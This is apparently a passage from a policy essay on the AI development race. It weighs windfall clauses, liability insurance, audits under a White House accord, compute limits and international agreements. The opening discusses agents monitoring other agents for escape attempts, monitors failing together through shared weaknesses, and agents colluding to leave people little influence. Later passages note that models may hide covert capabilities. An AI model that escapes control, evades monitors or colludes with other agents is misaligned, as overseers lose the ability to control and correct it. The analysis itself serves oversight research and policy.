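Agents can reliably keep each other in check only if they don't all fail together. Suppose three agents monitor a fourth, and each monitor misses 10 percent of the fourth agent's attempts to escape control. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one attempt in 1,000. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a weakness they all share, all three miss about 5 percent of attempts. Shared weaknesses seem likely when developers use similar training methods and data. Agents might also cooperate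 with each other, and even if they keep each other in check, people could be left with little influence.

The safety gained from more rivals must also outweigh the danger from a faster race. In Gan's model, going from two developers to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. To offset that increase, the third company's agents would have to prevent about 29 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. Companies and governments could get much of the safety benefit without a race by having agents from different developers monitor one another under a common speed limit.

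A different argument is that if careful developers pause, careless ones will take the lead. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. Hendrycks likewise expects that even if some developers build AI systems that care about people, less considerate systems built by others will outcompete them.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent if a careful company leads AI development and 40 percent if a careless one does. If both develop AI and each is equally likely to lead, the overall chance is 30 percent. If the careful company drops out, the chance rises to 40 percent, so staying in is safer. But if competition makes both companies hurry, and this raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points whichever one leads, the overall chance with both companies is also 40 percent. The careful company then doesn't reduce the risk by staying in.

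The argument therefore depends on the careful company being much safer than its rivals and not making them hurry much. It also depends on the rivals being able to keep up their pace without the leader's ideas. Anthropic's redactions suggest that its findings could speed others up, so if it stopped, its rivals might slow down too. The argument also gives no reason to oppose a pause that binds everyone.

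Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that they are needed for defence. AI is becoming extremely good at breaking into computers, and he sees only a short time in which to use the best models to secure critical systems. Stronger models could later help to stop rogue agents as they act or to invent new kinds of protection. If attackers will get such models anyway, defenders who slow down may have nothing good enough to stop them.

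Pachocki specifies that the defence needs powerful AI that is also aligned. If developers get a strong model sooner by doing less to check how it will behave, they may put an untrustworthy agent in charge of a power grid's security. A faster race also gives defenders less time to use the stronger tools it produces. Suppose attackers are always one generation of models behind. If a new generation arrives every 12 months, defenders have a year to repair the weaknesses that the newest model finds. If one arrives every six months, they have half as long.

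The case for speed is stronger when attackers make progress independently of the leading companies, for example in a state's secret programme, because slowing those companies would not slow the attackers. When attackers mostly copy or steal the leaders' work, restricting access to the strongest models and protecting them from theft could help defenders more than speed would. Pachocki himself warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

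### Safety that depends on weak models

In METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed the low risk from the company's models mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to alignment training or safeguards. They doubted that the available methods would have detected a higher risk. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but removed nothing.

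Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 10 percent chance that it is inclined to, and a 20 percent chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. If these are independent, the overall risk is 0.02 percent. If more capable models raise the first probability to 90 percent and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 1.8 percent, or 90 times as high. Better alignment and safeguards could bring it back to 0.02 percent by cutting the 10 and 20 percent figures by a factor of about 9.5 each.

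Competition pushes companies to make agents more capable because they earn money mainly from more capable models. But limited capability is also the main reason for thinking an agent is safe, and these improvements remove it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) starts its case with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists among its limitations that the models may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities or inclinations could change suddenly as models grow.

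Evaluators already find it hard to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do, so METR had to rely partly on background trends and information from Anthropic. If today's models would have taken two years to become dangerous at the old pace of progress, doubling that pace leaves only one year to improve alignment and safeguards.

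## What would change the incentives?

AI companies race because winning pays well, they can't see what their rivals are doing, nobody limits their speed, and other people would bear most of any harm the companies cause. Most proposals for safer development try to change one of these conditions.

### Sharing the prize

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which AI companies promise to donate much of any extremely large profits they make from AI. A company that would keep less of the prize has less reason to cut corners to win it. Bova and colleagues calculate how much difference this makes in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, companies choose their safety as if their enmity were multiplied by:

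(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Here *d* measures how much companies dislike the causes that get the money. It is 0 if a donation is as good to them as winning and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. For two companies with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capabilities, the formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| Share of the prize donated | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% | 67% |
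| Half | 42% | 52% | 67% |
| 90 percent | 10% | 17% | 67% |

The clause has no effect if companies hate where the money goes, so they would need some say in choosing the causes. But companies can gain from signing even if they lose some of the money's value. If they donate half the prize and d is 0.5, each company's average payoff rises by 44 percent, because a disaster is less likely to destroy the prize.

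Gan's model also suggests that a smaller prize would reduce the risk. In the model, cutting the prize by two-thirds lowers the share of computing power that racing developers put into capability research from 50 to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. A government could get the same effect without relying on anyone's promise by taxing the winner's profits.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed. No company would then risk giving its profits away while a rival kept everything, but one refusal would block the arrangement. The winner might also break its promise, and a company with extremely powerful AI might be able to obstruct the courts. OpenAI once made a similar promise, capping its investors' returns and committing the rest to its nonprofit parent, but it removed the caps when it restructured in 2025,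 leaving the nonprofit with about a quarter of the shares.

The model also assumes that companies can divide the prize. They can share money, but an executive who wants to decide humanity's future may not care much about losing half the profits.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes a developer count harm to strangers as its own loss. In the earlier example, a developer that bore a tenth of the damage from its agents closed a gap in its network but did not pay $6 million for monitoring or $15 million for an outside review. If it bore half the damage, it would also pay for monitoring, which would save it $15 million. It would pay for the review only if it bore more than three-quarters of the damage.

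However, a company can't pay more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that a sudden $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt several AI start-ups but not a company like Google. It was doubtful whether Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, would survive. Its survival is much less doubtful now, because its stock-market launch in November 2026 valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press.

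Trout doubts that a lack of money is the main problem, and does not expect Sam Altman or Elon Musk to behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. The companies are in a race they consider very important, their founders tend to be overconfident, and much of the benefit of safety research goes to rivals. Trout therefore wants frontier developers to buy insurance, so that someone outside the race has money at stake.

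Insurance can make people more careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. To limit it, an insurer can inspect its customers, charge the careful ones less and refuse to cover those who don't take basic precautions. Cyber insurers often require customers to use more than a password to log in. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its prices partly on what the inspections find. If an AI company paid $160 million a year for cover and could get 5 percent off by monitoring its agents, it would save $8 million, which is more than it would spend on monitoring in the example.

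The evidence that pressure from insurers improves safety is mixed. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who agreed to let insurers monitor them became 30 percent safer. Insurance seems to have reduced rare but severe pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but it had little effect on frequent small spills or made them worse. Trout concludes that insurers do the most good where accidents are rare and catastrophic and mainly harm people who aren't the company's customers, because customers already punish companies for ordinary product failures.

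A badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If a law made many companies buy about $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes. The largest companies would use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, and nobody outside the company would check its work. Trout proposes requiring only the few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, and banning captives.

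Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million. The government could encourage AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, as nuclear operators did. Each company would then have a reason to watch the others, because it would help pay for their disasters. If the companies refused, the government could make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

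A single insurer would probably do more to improve safety at the least careful companies than at the most careful ones. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company by what the rest of its industry does, so the insurer gains by bringing a careless company up to the usual standard. It may lose by raising that standard, because all its other customers would then be liable for more harm. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, would remove this problem.

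Some losses are too large for any insurer to cover. A $2 billion policy would not fully cover even the $5 billion accident in the earlier example, and nobody could collect on a policy after human extinction. A government can agree to pay for losses above the policy's limit, but if it doesn't charge for this, it gives companies free insurance and a reason to take more risk. Insurers have also done badly with dangers they never considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. If people gradually became unable to manage without AI, there would be no accident to claim for.

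Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the paper. The proposal also requires legislation, because Trout doesn't expect companies to buy this kind of insurance, or insurers to sell it, voluntarily.

### Audits and the White House accord

Audits tell people outside a development team whether its precautions work. They are the main part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.)

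According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should make sure the company fixes any problems. The original text had no dates. The companies agreed to some in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

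| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check that it is keeping its commitments |

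The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though Trump called it morally binding. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the terms amount to telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves".

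In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each company can still put as much computing power as it likes into capability research and still gains as much from arriving first. Turning the accord into law, which may eventually make sense according to its text, would make the audits compulsory but leave companies as free to race as before.

Audits could still make AI safer by improving safety work. If every company raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent. The improvement is small partly because companies would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 59 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, companies would cancel about a quarter to a third of the benefit by racing faster.

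Gan's main result follows almost directly from the assumption that the accord does not affect speed. In practice, an unfavorable audit might persuade a board to delay an AI model, although the accord doesn't let the auditor require a delay. Gan's model also can't show how well real auditors would do their job.

Audits might be more useful alongside a speed limit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a common pace more easily if each quickly finds out when another breaks it. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so their rivals may learn very little.

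### Limiting speed

If every company has to follow the same limits on the pace of AI development, each can slow down without falling behind. A government could limit how much computing power companies use for research, or forbid them to continue development until they meet a safety standard.

Under the AI Futures Project's version of a safety standard, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum. Companies could then compete partly on safety, because one that proved its models safe sooner could move on sooner. But this depends on the assessors being right, and METR was not confident that current methods would detect a higher risk from Anthropic's models.

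Officials can count chips more easily than they can measure risk, but a limit on computing power would have to be strict. In Gan's model, cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff only from 18 to 22 months, because companies keep adding computing power. Researchers also learn to get more from the same chips, so the limit would need to fall over time.

The United States has moved slightly in this direction. In July 2025, the administration was still arguing that a hands-off policy was the best way to win a race with China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In 2026, Trump signed an order under which the government reviews powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft allowed 90 days for the review, but the signed order cut this to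 30 after the industry objected. A month is enough time to find some faults, but it would hardly slow a race that lasts years, and companies can continue their research during the review. But the White House has also proposed a national framework that would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity.

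If the nonprofits won, five leading rivals would have to stop at the same time, which none of them will do alone. But the court's order would not bind developers that aren't defendants, including those in China. A judge may also be reluctant to settle such a large question under a law about business practices. Even if the case fails, it could make executives more careful about admitting in public that their products are dangerous.

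### Limits on general agents

A government could instead restrict the kind of system companies build, by banning those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anthony Aguirre objects to this combination, and would also make developers of such systems strictly liable for harm, so they would save money by leaving out one of the three properties. Developers could still compete to build better medical tools or driverless cars, but would lose much of the reward for building the systems that are hardest to control.

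Such a law would be difficult to write. Owners can quickly lift the limits they put on a general model, so a rule about products would be easy to get around. A rule about the underlying models would also affect chatbots and other tools. A limit would have been much easier to pass before coding agents became popular, and companies already spend billions of dollars a year on them.

### Agreements between countries

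British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to negotiate the Manchester Compact. His office's November announcement lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. None of these limits the speed of development, so the compact would have much the same effect on the race as Gan expects from the White House accord, unless "human oversight" came to mean that a person must approve what agents do. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British companies may therefore face no new rules until there is a global agreement.

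*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down.

Countries would follow such an agreement only if they could check on each other. If everyone slows down equally, no one loses their place, but a country that secretly speeds up can still take the lead. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are and how they are used. Finding them may be the easier part, since few factories make such chips and large data centres use a lot of electricity. Learning how they are used may be harder, because the same chips can serve customers or train new models.

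Suppose an agreement allows each country to use 5 percent of its computing power for capability research, and one secretly uses 20 percent. In Gan's model, four times the computing power doubles the pace. If inspectors took six months to notice, the cheater would be about six months ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's highest estimate of the American lead is also six months. Inspectors would therefore need frequent access, and each country would want proof that the inspectors weren't stealing its secrets. The countries would also have to agree beforehand on what happens to a cheater. In their planned dialogue, the United States and China would share methods for testing models, which does not require either country to open its data centres.

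### If someone stays out

The proposals differ in how much they depend on everyone taking part:

| Proposal | If one company refuses | If one country refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | It never takes effect | It never takes effect if that country has a serious competitor |
| Liability and insurance | A company can't refuse a law where it does business | Developers elsewhere become more careful, but their costs rise |
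| Audits | They can still find faults at other companies | They can still find faults in other countries |
| Speed limit | It loses much of its benefit unless it is law | The country that refuses may take the lead |
| Limit on general agents | Buyers may switch to that company | Other countries can ban its agents at home, but not abroad |

In Gan's model, if one of three developers limits research to 5 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 percent. If all three do, it falls to 40 percent. The policies that could slow the race most also require the most cooperation, so a country that wants to act alone would do better to start with liability and audits, which bring some benefit at once and don't require it to give up much of its lead.

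### Cost, innovation and power

In Sytsma's median case, getting self-replicating agents a year earlier was worth 60 percent of a year's GDP. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would therefore have to lower the probability of a catastrophe costing ten years' GDP by at least six percentage points. In Gan's baseline, a common rule that causes at most 12 months' delay lowers that probability by 28 points. Someone who puts the total risk at 5 percent would not expect any delay to lower it by six points, but might still support one if the catastrophe were human extinction, which would be far worse than losing ten years' GDP. Delay could also lead to more deaths if it postponed AI's discovery of new medicines.

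Rules may also keep new companies out. A start-up could struggle to pay for auditors and insurance that Google can easily afford. To avoid this, Trout would apply the rules only to the few developers at the frontier. He also argues that banning captive insurers protects competition, because the largest companies would otherwise use them to insure themselves and leave smaller ones unable to find cover.

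The most serious political objection is that companies could use a slowdown to protect their position. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so they can slow down together. By "moat-digging", the administration means that the companies want to keep rivals out. That suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to agree on the pace of research could be tempted to agree on prices too. Gan suggests treating agreements on research speed and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. A legislature could also set the pace itself, so that the companies would not need to negotiate it.

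Governments could also gain too much power. An agency able to inspect every large data centre and stop any training run could favour one company or take the best models for itself. Independent courts and inspectors from several countries would make this harder, but would also slow the response when someone broke the rules.
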